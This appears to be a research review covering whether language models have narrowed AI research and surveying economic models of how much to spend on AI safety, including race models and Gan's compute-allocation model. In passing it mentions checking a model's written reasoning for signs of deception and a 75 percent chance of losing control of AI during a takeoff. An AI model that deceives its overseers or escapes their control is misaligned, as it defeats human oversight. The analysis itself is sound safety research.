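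Almost all large language models now use a neural network called a transformer, which compares each token with the others in a passage, so doubling the length of the passage roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models keep a compact running summary instead, so doubling the length only doubles the work. But a design can need less arithmetic and still run slowly on chips made for something else. Suppose a rival needs half as many calculations as a transformer, but a chip reaches 60 percent of its top speed when running the transformer and only 20 percent when running the rival. The rival will take one and a half times as long, and anyone who times the two will probably think it is the worse design.

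Hooker warned that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to pursue ideas that don't suit them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this warning to text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing one token after another. Hardware optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion even if it would be better in the long run. However, *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence hardware, because writing algorithms for a new kind of chip before it is widely available helps create a market for it.

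Software has a similar effect. A student who works on transformers can download tested code and trained models, while one with a new design may spend a year writing the basic tools. Reviewers then expect a comparison with the best existing system, which thousands of engineers may have tuned. Chollet told Patel that benchmarks become popular only when existing methods can already make some progress on them, because one group's breakthrough prompts others to try to beat it. He also said the big laboratories had tried his test, got bad results and published nothing.

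Investors tend to back designs that already have paying customers. Their choices also affect academic careers, because 70 percent of new PhDs in the field go straight to industry, according to research cited in *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025).

A small example shows how an industry can keep funding the design with worse long-term prospects. Design A scores 10 and gains 2 points a year if it gets the industry's whole budget. Design B scores 6 and would gain 3 points a year on the same budget. If everyone switched to B, it would reach 18 after four years, the same score A would have reached, and would be ahead of A's path from then on. But a company with a twentieth of the budget can raise B's score by only 0.15 points a year, and would be selling an inferior product in the meantime. The economist Daron Acemoglu has modelled a similar problem, in which researchers have strong incentives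 to improve the leading technology even when society would benefit from maintaining an alternative.

Nobody knows how fast a rival design would improve, and most rivals to a successful design are probably worse. The best possible design would also attract specialised chips, free software and investors. Lock-in could therefore keep the field on an inferior design, but signs of lock-in don't show that the current design is inferior.

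### Whether AI research has narrowed

The best-known attempt to measure this is *A narrowing of AI research?* by Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020). They started with 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website for papers that may not yet be peer reviewed. They identified the AI papers by subject label and vocabulary, then used an algorithm to group words that often appear together into topics. After removing topics that were too general or hard to interpret, they had more than 550.

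They measured diversity in three ways. Balance asks how evenly the papers are spread over the topics. The Weitzman measure adds up how different the topics are from one another and ignores how many papers each one has. The Rao-Stirling measure combines the two ideas by summing

*pᵢ* × *pⱼ* × *dᵢⱼ*

over all pairs of topics, where *pᵢ* and *pⱼ* are the topics' shares of research and *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between them.

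Suppose a field has only three topics: vision, language and symbolic logic. Vision and language are 0.2 apart, and logic is 0.9 from each of them. If each topic has a third of the papers, the Rao-Stirling score is 0.22. If vision and language grow to 45 percent each and logic shrinks to 10 percent, the score falls to 0.12. The Weitzman measure doesn't change, because all three topics still exist. If the field also grew from 100 papers to 1,000, logic would have gone from about 33 papers to 100, so the Rao-Stirling score would have fallen even though the amount of work on logic tripled.

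On the balance and Rao-Stirling measures, the diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and then stagnated from 2017. The Weitzman measure rose earlier and more smoothly. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different algorithm, a different definition of AI and an equal number of papers from each year. The results were similar, though diversity declined in some versions. This is better evidence that diversity stopped growing than that it fell. The study predates ChatGPT, so it is about deep learning as a whole.

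The researchers also compared random samples of 1,000 papers with and without company authors. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on subjects such as recommendation systems, advertising and graphics chips, while universities did relatively more work on health, law and ethics.

A comparison of 188 individual organisations gave less certain results. After allowing for how many papers each published, companies' research appeared less diverse than that of other organisations in 15 of 18 versions of the analysis, but the difference was statistically clear in only five. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley had some of the narrowest research, along with Google and Microsoft. Elite universities work closely with companies, and 60 percent of company papers had a university co-author. Company papers also received about twice as many citations as others.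 Companies could therefore have narrowed university research, but Klinger and colleagues did not test whether collaboration changed what anyone studied.

### What later studies found

More recent evidence does show a fall in diversity, at least across computer science as a whole. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms used in pairs of papers, scoring each pair from 0 (identical terms) to 1 (no terms in common). The average score for computer science papers fell almost steadily from 2015 to 2025, while physics and mathematics barely changed. The fall began well before ChatGPT and seems to have slowed slightly since 2021. The researchers attribute it to the field's growing concentration on deep learning and generative AI.

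Some of this may be a change in how people write. In medicine and biology, Bekkerman and colleagues found that much of the apparent fall in diversity came from standard passages about licences and authors' contributions. They removed 105 such phrases from those papers, but report no similar correction for computer science. Computer science papers have become more standardised too, with the share following one seven-section template rising from 1 percent to 19 percent over the decade.

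Counts of papers on particular subjects are easier to interpret. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that by 2024 more than 60 percent of papers at the leading conferences on language, and about 20 percent at the leading conferences on machine learning, were about large language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted papers with "language model" among their keywords at five major AI conferences.

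| Year | All papers | Language-model papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,733 | Under 340 | Over 8,390 |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 | 11,177 |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 | 16,080 |

Language models went from less than 4 percent of the papers to 19 percent in three years, but the number of other papers also grew, by about 90 percent. World models went from 4 papers in 2023 to 40 in 2025, and state space models from 3 to 42. Both are still tiny subjects, but they grew faster than the conferences did. (The "other" column is somewhat too large, because a paper can use a language model without naming it in the keywords.)

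At ACL, the main language conference, the number of papers on several older problems, such as working out which word a pronoun refers to, levelled off or fell. Language models can often do such tasks without a special program, so part of the decline may be researchers leaving problems that no longer need them. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) finds that the number of papers on classical machine-learning subjects fell between 2019–2021 and 2022–2024. But seven of the ten fastest-growing subjects were in computer vision, so language models were not the only subject attracting researchers. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) tracks 150 AI topics by their share of papers and finds 45 rising, 71 stable and 34 falling. It connects the falling group with the growing dominance of deep learning.

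These studies support a weaker claim than Chollet's. Language models have taken a much larger share of research, and they probably drew some people away from particular subjects. But the field grew so fast that most alternatives could lose share while gaining researchers. By Chollet's own rough estimate, the field has grown a thousandfold since 2015. If 95 percent of researchers now worked on language models, the remaining 5 percent would still be 50 times as many people as the whole field had then. Those researchers might get less attention and fewer chips, and the most talented people might work on language models instead, but paper counts don't measure any of this.

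### Money for other designs

LeCun's company, AMI, raised $1.03 billion, which shows that an alternative to large language models can attract a lot of money. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde* puts its valuation at $3.5 billion. The company will start with research and only gradually take on commercial partners, so its investors have accepted some delay. Money.bg also mentions World Labs, founded by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, and Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates virtual worlds where AI agents can learn by trial and error.

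World models still receive far less money than large language models, however. AMI's $1.03 billion is about what Anthropic spent in one month of early 2026 on compute for training, research and internal use. If testing the alternatives properly requires experiments at that scale, the funding gap is a serious obstacle. The gap matters less if they still need basic ideas, because a billion dollars will pay a lot of researchers, and ten times as much might not produce the ideas ten times sooner.

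The success of language models may also have helped AMI. It persuaded investors that AI could be enormously valuable, and some then looked for the next design. Without that success, LeCun might have faced less competition for chips and staff but found far fewer investors willing to give him a billion dollars. People who argue that language models crowd out other kinds of AI usually overlook this, because they assume the money now going to AI would have gone to AI anyway.

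### What the ARC-AGI-2 scores show

Chollet designed a test called ARC to measure whether a system can handle problems it hasn't seen before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids of symbols. The system has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only simple ideas such as counting and symmetry. Chollet told Patel that ordinary people scored about 85 percent on the original version, while a language model not adapted to the test would score almost zero.

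ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version, built to expose the limits of such models. The best score on it rose from 3.0 percent in May 2025 to 92.5 percent in July 2026. This is strong evidence against Chollet's 2024 claim that existing methods had reached a plateau. He said then that he would change his mind about language models if he saw them adapt to new tasks in many cases. Puzzles designed to be unfamiliar are a reasonable test of that, but he also said he would want to know how a model got its score. If developers had trained it on millions of similar puzzles, he would still call the result memorisation.

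Chollet could also reply that the models changed. In 2024 he told Patel that the hard part was getting a system to reason through a new problem, and that more data and larger models would not be enough. Patel described the opposing view, that companies could add this ability fairly easily through reinforcement learning. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train leading models to reason at length before they answer. So Chollet may have been right that language models needed something more, but the companies found much of it while building language models. That makes it harder to call those models an "off-ramp" from the path to AGI, as he did.

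The scores are much weaker evidence about LeCun's objections. A model could solve every ARC grid puzzle and still be poor at predicting what will happen when a robot pushes a glass, or at remembering what it learned last month.

The scores also don't show what the alternatives would have achieved with the same money. Language models had the largest budgets, the best-suited chips and many engineers working to improve them. With those resources, world models or program search might have reached 92.5 percent sooner, or never. Finding out would require comparing designs at similar levels of spending, and nobody has spent as much on the alternatives. Comparing how fast each design improves per dollar at small scales would be cheaper, but it could mislead, since deep learning looked unimpressive for decades before it had enough data and computing power.

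Putting most of the money into language models seems to have paid off better than critics expected in 2024, but it may still have been a mistake to put so little into everything else. Adding $10 billion to a $100 billion language model budget would probably change the result only slightly, but $10 billion is about ten times what AMI has raised.

### What a change of design would mean for safety

The dominant design also determines which systems safety researchers can study. Khanbayov and Kurban found that the number of papers on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the step-by-step procedures inside a neural network, rose from 13 in 2023 to 100 in 2025. They attribute the growth to the spread of large models, which made it more urgent to understand them. This spread also gave researchers plenty of models to examine, but most of what they learned is about transformers.

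If the industry moved to another design, some safety work on language models would become obsolete. Safety teams can now check a language model's written reasoning for signs of deception. AMI's approach learns abstract representations of a scene, and a system that planned entirely in those would produce no written reasoning to check. Methods for finding a concept inside a transformer might need rebuilding too. Other work would carry over more easily. A rule that stops an AI agent from deleting files without permission doesn't depend on how the agent reached its decision, and a test of whether a system can help someone make a weapon would need only modest changes.

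Suppose half of a safety team's findings apply only to transformers, and there is a 20 percent chance that the industry will abandon transformers within ten years. The expected loss is a tenth of the findings, which hardly justifies leaving language model research now. But the loss would come all at once, when companies were deploying a new kind of system that few safety researchers understood. That is a reason for at least a few people to study the most likely successors early.

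Safety researchers would not have much to study yet, because AMI has given no date for its first world model. The company says it wants its systems to be controllable and safe, but outsiders can't test that claim until there is a product. LeCun himself is not worried about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*), so safety researchers who are worried may need to fund this work themselves.

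The change may also be gradual. Techniques de l'Ingénieur notes that AMI now presents world models as a complement to language models, whereas LeCun had earlier presented the two as opposed. A robot might use a language model to understand an instruction and a world model to plan its movements. Much of the existing research would still apply to the language model, but safety researchers would also have to learn how the two models behave together, since a harmless instruction could lead to a dangerous plan.

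## Economic models of how much to spend on safety

Economists have built several models of how much to spend on AI safety and who should pay for it. The models can show what follows from a guess about how much danger a given amount of safety research removes, and which other guesses change the answer. They cannot supply the missing measurements, of which that number is the most important.

### What a society should pay to reduce the risk

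Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a person who cares only about their own consumption and survival. The person has an income *y*, spends *x* of it on reducing the risk from AI, and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise

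*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × *V*,

where *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from consumption and *V* is the present value of the rest of their life. At the best *x*, the last dollar of consumption given up costs as much as the extra safety is worth, so *u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × *V*. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *u*′(*c*) × *c* gives a simple rule:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*.

Here *s* is the share of income to spend on safety, δ is the risk, and *v* is the value of the person's remaining life divided by their consumption. The effectiveness η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent.

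US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety regulations, and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so *v* is about 180. Jones assumes a risk of 1 percent and an effectiveness of 0.01, which he considers low. The rule then gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or about 1.8 percent of GDP. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

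His full model replaces the fixed effectiveness with diminishing returns. In the baseline, the risk without any spending is 1 percent, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If the danger arrives in ten years, Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year until then. The figure falls to 8.3 percent if either the risk or the value of a life is half as large, and to 5.9 percent if only a fifth of the risk is removable. It rises to 29.5 percent if people also care a little about future generations. Across 10 million combinations of assumptions, the average was 8.1 percent, but in a third of them the best amount was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

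These percentages fail a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per American, at $85,000 of GDP per person. In return, the risk falls from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The March 2025 draft seems to mix its units. Its figure of 180 is the value of a life divided by one year's consumption, but the spending lasts ten years. Dividing by ten years' consumption gives about 18, and the rule of thumb then gives 0.18 percent of GDP instead of 1.8.

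Jones's broader case for spending more is stronger if the risk is higher. Under his baseline assumption about how effective the spending is, the first dollar breaks even when the risk is about 2.5 percent. In a survey he cites, the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

The first dollars may also reduce risk far more than Jones assumes. Under his baseline, $1 billion removes only about 0.002 percent of the removable risk. Philanthropists gave roughly $550 million for AI safety in 2025, and in a field that small, another billion could plausibly remove much more. If it removed 0.1 percent of the removable risk, it would be worth about $17 billion to Americans alone, even with a total risk of 1 percent. The case for spending therefore depends mostly on how much risk the next billion would remove, and Jones has no data on that.

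Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid even a roughly 1 percent risk of doom, and they conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But their calculation assumes that the payment makes a good outcome certain. Ten percent is therefore a minimum for what complete protection would be worth, and it doesn't show how much to spend on measures that only partly reduce the risk.

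### The cost of delay

Moving resources from capability research to safety usually delays new capabilities, so people lose the benefits they would have had in the meantime. If powerful AI would improve life as much as a 10 percent rise in consumption would, a year's delay loses each person the equivalent of a tenth of a year's consumption. If a person's remaining life is worth 180 years' consumption, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.1/180, or about 0.06 percentage points.

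A delay does much more harm if AI would save lives. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If AI could prevent half of those deaths, almost 0.4 percent of the population would die because of a year's delay, so the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it caused. Someone who also values future generations would accept a longer delay, because extinction would prevent those people from ever living, whereas a delay only makes them wait for better technology.

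Jones found something similar in a 2024 paper on whether to continue AI development at all. He assumed that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), he found that the growth is worth the risk only if people keep getting substantial satisfaction from extra consumption as they grow richer, or if they expect AI to lengthen their lives a great deal. Someone who already lives comfortably has little reason to risk their life to become ten times richer, but good reason to risk it for a chance at curing a disease that will otherwise kill them.

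### When faster progress lowers the total risk

Delay can also be dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) separate the risk of remaining at a given level of technology, which grows with every year spent there, from the risk of moving to the next level. In Gan's summary, their result is that faster development can lower total risk when staying at the current level is unsafe. Jones calls the period they have in mind a "time of perils", when people have technology advanced enough to destroy them but are not yet rich enough to spend what they should on protection.

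A hazard is the chance of catastrophe in a period, given that none has happened yet. Suppose the present level of technology carries a hazard of 1 percent a year for 50 years, and the move to a safer level adds a one-time hazard of 0.2. The total hazard, *H*, is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), or 50 percent. If development goes twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 25 years, *H* falls to 0.45, and the probability falls to 36 percent.

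The benefit disappears if the faster move is more dangerous because people have had less time to learn how to make it safely. If the one-time hazard rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the total is 0.75, slightly worse than before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as a single quantity that can advance faster or slower. Their result therefore supports speeding up technology in general, including protective technology, more than it supports speeding up AI capabilities while safety research continues at its old pace.

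### Why competing developers underspend

All of these calculations estimate what would be best for society as a whole, but a company in a race has other incentives. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives the standard model. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

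Suppose two teams both know that one of them leads by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it only with a safety level below *s* − 0.2, so its expected payoff from overtaking is also below *s* − 0.2. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity. The leader can stay ahead with safety up to the point where these payoffs are equal, which is *s* = 0.2/*e*. With full enmity (*e* = 1), safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. At *e* = 0.5 the chance is 60 percent, and at *e* = 0.2 the leader can be completely safe and still win.

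Adding teams makes an AI race more dangerous by shrinking the leader's lead. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the best team leads the second best by an average of one third when there are two teams and one sixth when there are five. *Racing to the precipice* also finds, according to its abstract, that information about rivals increases the danger, and that extra teams and enmity between teams matter most when risk-taking is more important than skill in developing AI.

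The model assumes that safety work slows a developer down. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) states more carefully that safety work can add to a developer's speed, as long as it adds less than the other things the company could buy. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster harms every firm equally. A company that expected to survive its rival's accident would have different incentives.

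Policy can change what safety costs a developer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) examine compute prices and safety subsidies in a model where racing developers divide the compute they buy between safety and performance. A subsidy may not work as intended. If it halves the price of safety compute, a company that used to spend $20 million on it can buy the same amount for $10 million and put the other $10 million into performance. The race would then be faster and no safer unless the company chose to buy more safety compute at the lower price.

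In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed. Above a critical number of firms, reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for the firms themselves, but they still race to build it.

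Suppose winning without a catastrophe is worth 100 to a company, a catastrophe is worth −120, and the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 120 = −10 on average, and losing to a rival is worth −60. Each company would prefer that nobody built the system, which is worth 0, but if it expects a rival to go ahead, it does better by trying to win. In this model, giving each company more resources always speeds up the race. Whether it also makes the result more dangerous depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical number. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources or a cautious public competitor can sometimes help.

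### Gan's model of a laboratory's compute

Race models usually assume a trade-off between safety and speed. Gan's model also includes paying customers, so he can ask whether extra safety compute should come from serving them or from capability research. He assumes that the laboratory starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent in serving customers. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff", from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. Total compute doubles every six months.

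The risk figures are also assumptions. Gan takes a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI during the takeoff from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The paper is a preprint. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and he says he checked all of the output.

Safety research builds knowledge, which lowers the hazard of every later model. The speed of learning depends on safety's share of compute, *s*:

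*y* = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(*s*/5%).

At the starting share of 5 percent, monthly learning, *y*, is 1. Half of that learning needs no dedicated compute, because a laboratory also learns from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so its returns diminish. Doubling the starting share to 10 percent raises *y* to about 1.21. Nearly tripling it to 14.8 percent raises *y* to 0.5 + 0.5 × √2.95 ≈ 1.36, or 36 percent more learning a month.

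The extra learning matters because it accumulates. In Gan's model, knowledge *S* multiplies the hazard by e^(−*S*). At the starting share, the laboratory adds 0.086 to *S* each month, or 1.55 over 18 months. Learning 36 percent faster adds another 0.56, which cuts the hazard at the end of the 18 months by a further 43 percent. The reduction is smaller in earlier months because the laboratory has had less time to learn. Over the whole takeoff, total hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.86, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 58 percent.

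If customers give up the compute, their share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, and no new capability is delayed. Gan assumes that the value of their service rises with the square root of the compute they get, so that value falls by 1 − √(35.2/45), or about 11.5 percent. He uses this loss as the budget when he compares policies.

Taking compute from capability research slows progress, but less than proportionally. Research speed in the model also varies with the square root of compute, so halving research compute reduces speed to 71 percent. With a fixed stock of chips, an 18-month programme would finish 7.5 months late. But compute keeps growing, so the delayed laboratory does its later work with more chips than it would have had on the original schedule, and it finishes after about 22.1 months, 4.1 months late.

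### Spending early

If safety gets its compute early, the probability of catastrophe falls to 51 percent, with customers giving up the same total amount of service. In the best schedule Gan found, safety starts with more than a third of all compute, and its share shrinks in steps until it returns to 5 percent halfway to the final capability level. A simpler schedule gives safety 25.8 percent for roughly the first year and 5 percent after that, which brings the probability to 52 percent.

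Early spending on safety works well because knowledge gained at the start protects against every later danger, and three quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of capability development, which takes only about three months at full speed. Customers also lose less from an early cut, because both the models and the stock of chips improve later.

In older growth models, by contrast, societies shift resources towards safety as they get richer. Gan attributes the difference partly to his own assumptions. He gives a unit of customer service the same weight at every date, whereas in the growth models consumption is less valuable to a richer society. He also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. Even in his model, spending early could be a mistake if safety research became much more productive as models improved, because researchers would get more from the same compute by waiting.

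The absolute figures scale with the assumed initial risk. If that risk is 25 percent, a constant safety share lowers it to 16 percent and early spending lowers it to 14 percent. If it is 5 percent, early spending lowers it to 2.6 percent. The proportional benefit is similar because Gan keeps the same assumption about how well safety research works. He bases that assumption on another judgment by the AI Futures Project, which he interprets to mean that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If the pause lowered it only to 50 percent, the constant safety share would leave a risk of 63 percent instead of 58 percent. The model therefore can't be evidence that safety research works, because it uses an estimate of that effect as an input.

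### Customers or capability research

When 14.8 percent of compute goes to safety, moving another percentage point there from capability research reduces hazard by 25 percent more than moving it from customers. Both changes add the same amount of safety compute, while slowing capability research also gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new model. But slower research leaves the world exposed to each model for longer, which cancels part of the benefit.

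How much customers lose from a delay depends on whether they can use the laboratory's chips as soon as the takeoff ends and the laboratory no longer needs them for capability research. If they can, they go without a large increase in service for every month of delay. If they can't, because the chips suit only training or demand is too low, they lose little beyond getting better models later.

| One percentage point of extra safety compute | Hazard removed | Cost to customers (index units) | Hazard removed per unit of cost |
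|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Taken from research, if customers can use 95% of compute afterwards | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Taken from research, if customers can use only 45% afterwards | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

The next unit of safety compute should come from customers if they can use more than 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff, and from capability research if they can use less. At exactly 63.5 percent, the two sources are equally good.

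The threshold moves a great deal when Gan changes his assumptions:

- With 65 percent of compute in capability research instead of 50, it rises to 97 percent, because each point taken from such a large share causes less delay.
- If research speed were fully proportional to compute, it would fall to 41 percent, because every cut would cause more delay.
- If nine tenths of safety learning needed no dedicated compute, it would rise to 116 percent. Customers can never use more than 100 percent, so research should then pay in every case.
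- If customers gave up about a third of their service instead of 11.5 percent, it would rise to 107 percent, because each further cut in what little compute they had left would hurt more.

The threshold depends most on how customers value extra service, and hardly at all on the length of the takeoff or the assumed probability of catastrophe. If the value of their service rose in direct proportion to compute, the threshold would be 36.5 percent. But estimates of how buyers respond to the price of AI output suggest that the value of extra service falls off very fast, and a formula based on those estimates puts the threshold at nearly 60,000 percent. Such a number is mainly evidence that an outsider can't calculate the threshold reliably.

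Gan argues that extra compute for safety at Anthropic should come from capability research. In his model, research is the right source whenever its share of compute spending exceeds about 64 percent, and at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But the 73 percent includes free users and internal work, as he acknowledges, so research's share could be below 64 percent.

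Whether a modest safety budget comes from customers or research also makes little difference to the risk. When customers can use the freed chips, the best plans Gan found take almost nothing from research. When they can't, allowing cuts to research lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2.9 percentage points with constant shares and by 0.9 if safety spending comes early. Moving customer-funded safety spending to the start lowers it by 6.7 points. The choice matters much more for large sacrifices. If customers gave up about 69 percent of their service and couldn't use the freed chips, cutting research as well would lower the risk from 30 percent to 14.5 percent.

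### Why spillover is the costliest unknown

A regulator would have to set the shares before knowing how safety research works. Gan compares 13 possibilities, including that safety research is less productive than expected, that its findings partly stop working on stronger models, and that it also advances capability. For each possibility, he calculates how much lower the risk would have been if the regulator had known it in advance and chosen the best constant shares.

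When safety work has no capability spillover, knowing in advance would have lowered the risk by at most 0.15 points at the 11.5 percent budget. With spillover, the difference is as much as 5.9 points. In the spillover cases, Gan assumes that a unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research does, so raising safety's share from 5 to 14.5 percent speeds up capability research by about 2 percent.

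That small acceleration raises the danger only slightly, from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. More is lost through the regulator's caution. Faster progress gives customers better service sooner, which makes up for some of the compute they lose, so the laboratory could have done more safety research within the same budget. A regulator who doesn't know about the spillover has to choose a share that would fit the budget without it, so that extra research isn't done. The result also depends on the budget being a limit on lost customer service. If the main concern were to keep dangerous systems from arriving sooner, the acceleration would matter more.

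Learning about spillover would change the regulator's decision more than resolving any other unknown, but low productivity in safety research is far more dangerous. If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the chosen shares leave a 97 percent probability of catastrophe. Knowing this in advance wouldn't help, because no affordable constant share does better. If the danger also continues at full strength after the takeoff, the probability rises to above 99 percent.

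Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows that a regulator who promises to limit both risk and delay may be unable to do both if safety research is less productive than expected. In his scenario, the final model without any protection is about 57 times as dangerous as a ceiling of roughly 1 percent a month allows. Meeting the ceiling requires halving the hazard almost six times. At the assumed productivity, that takes at least 17 months with every chip in safety research, and a 12-month delay would allow 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

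### Adding rivals

These calculations cover one regulated laboratory and represent its competitors only as a limit on delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same assumptions to three laboratories racing for a commercial prize. The laboratories finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If they agreed on the research share that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability would be about 4 percent.

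At racing speed, an extra month of delay would lower total hazard by about 0.083. Each laboratory counts only a third of that benefit, since the rest goes to its rivals, and it loses 0.25 percent of its payoff by waiting a month. Without a prize for winning, it would accept the delay if total hazard fell by more than 3 × 0.0025 = 0.0075. The 0.083 reduction is well above that, so the prize must be what keeps the laboratories racing in the model. However, Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would put half their compute into research, which makes the 18-month race an assumption of the model, not evidence of how real companies behave. He couldn't find a contest strength that produced this split when the takeoff was shorter than about 13 months.

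Requiring every laboratory to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety lowers the racing risk only to 54 percent, which is far above the level under an agreement on speed. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the agreed pace. But Gan concedes that real companies keep findings private and that foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

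Companies can watch one another and respond, but models with a single decision leave this out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep adjusting their speed while both face the same risk of disaster. A permanent race is possible when the risk is low but not when it is high. Cooperation is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities, because a rival may have pulled ahead in private long before it releases a product.
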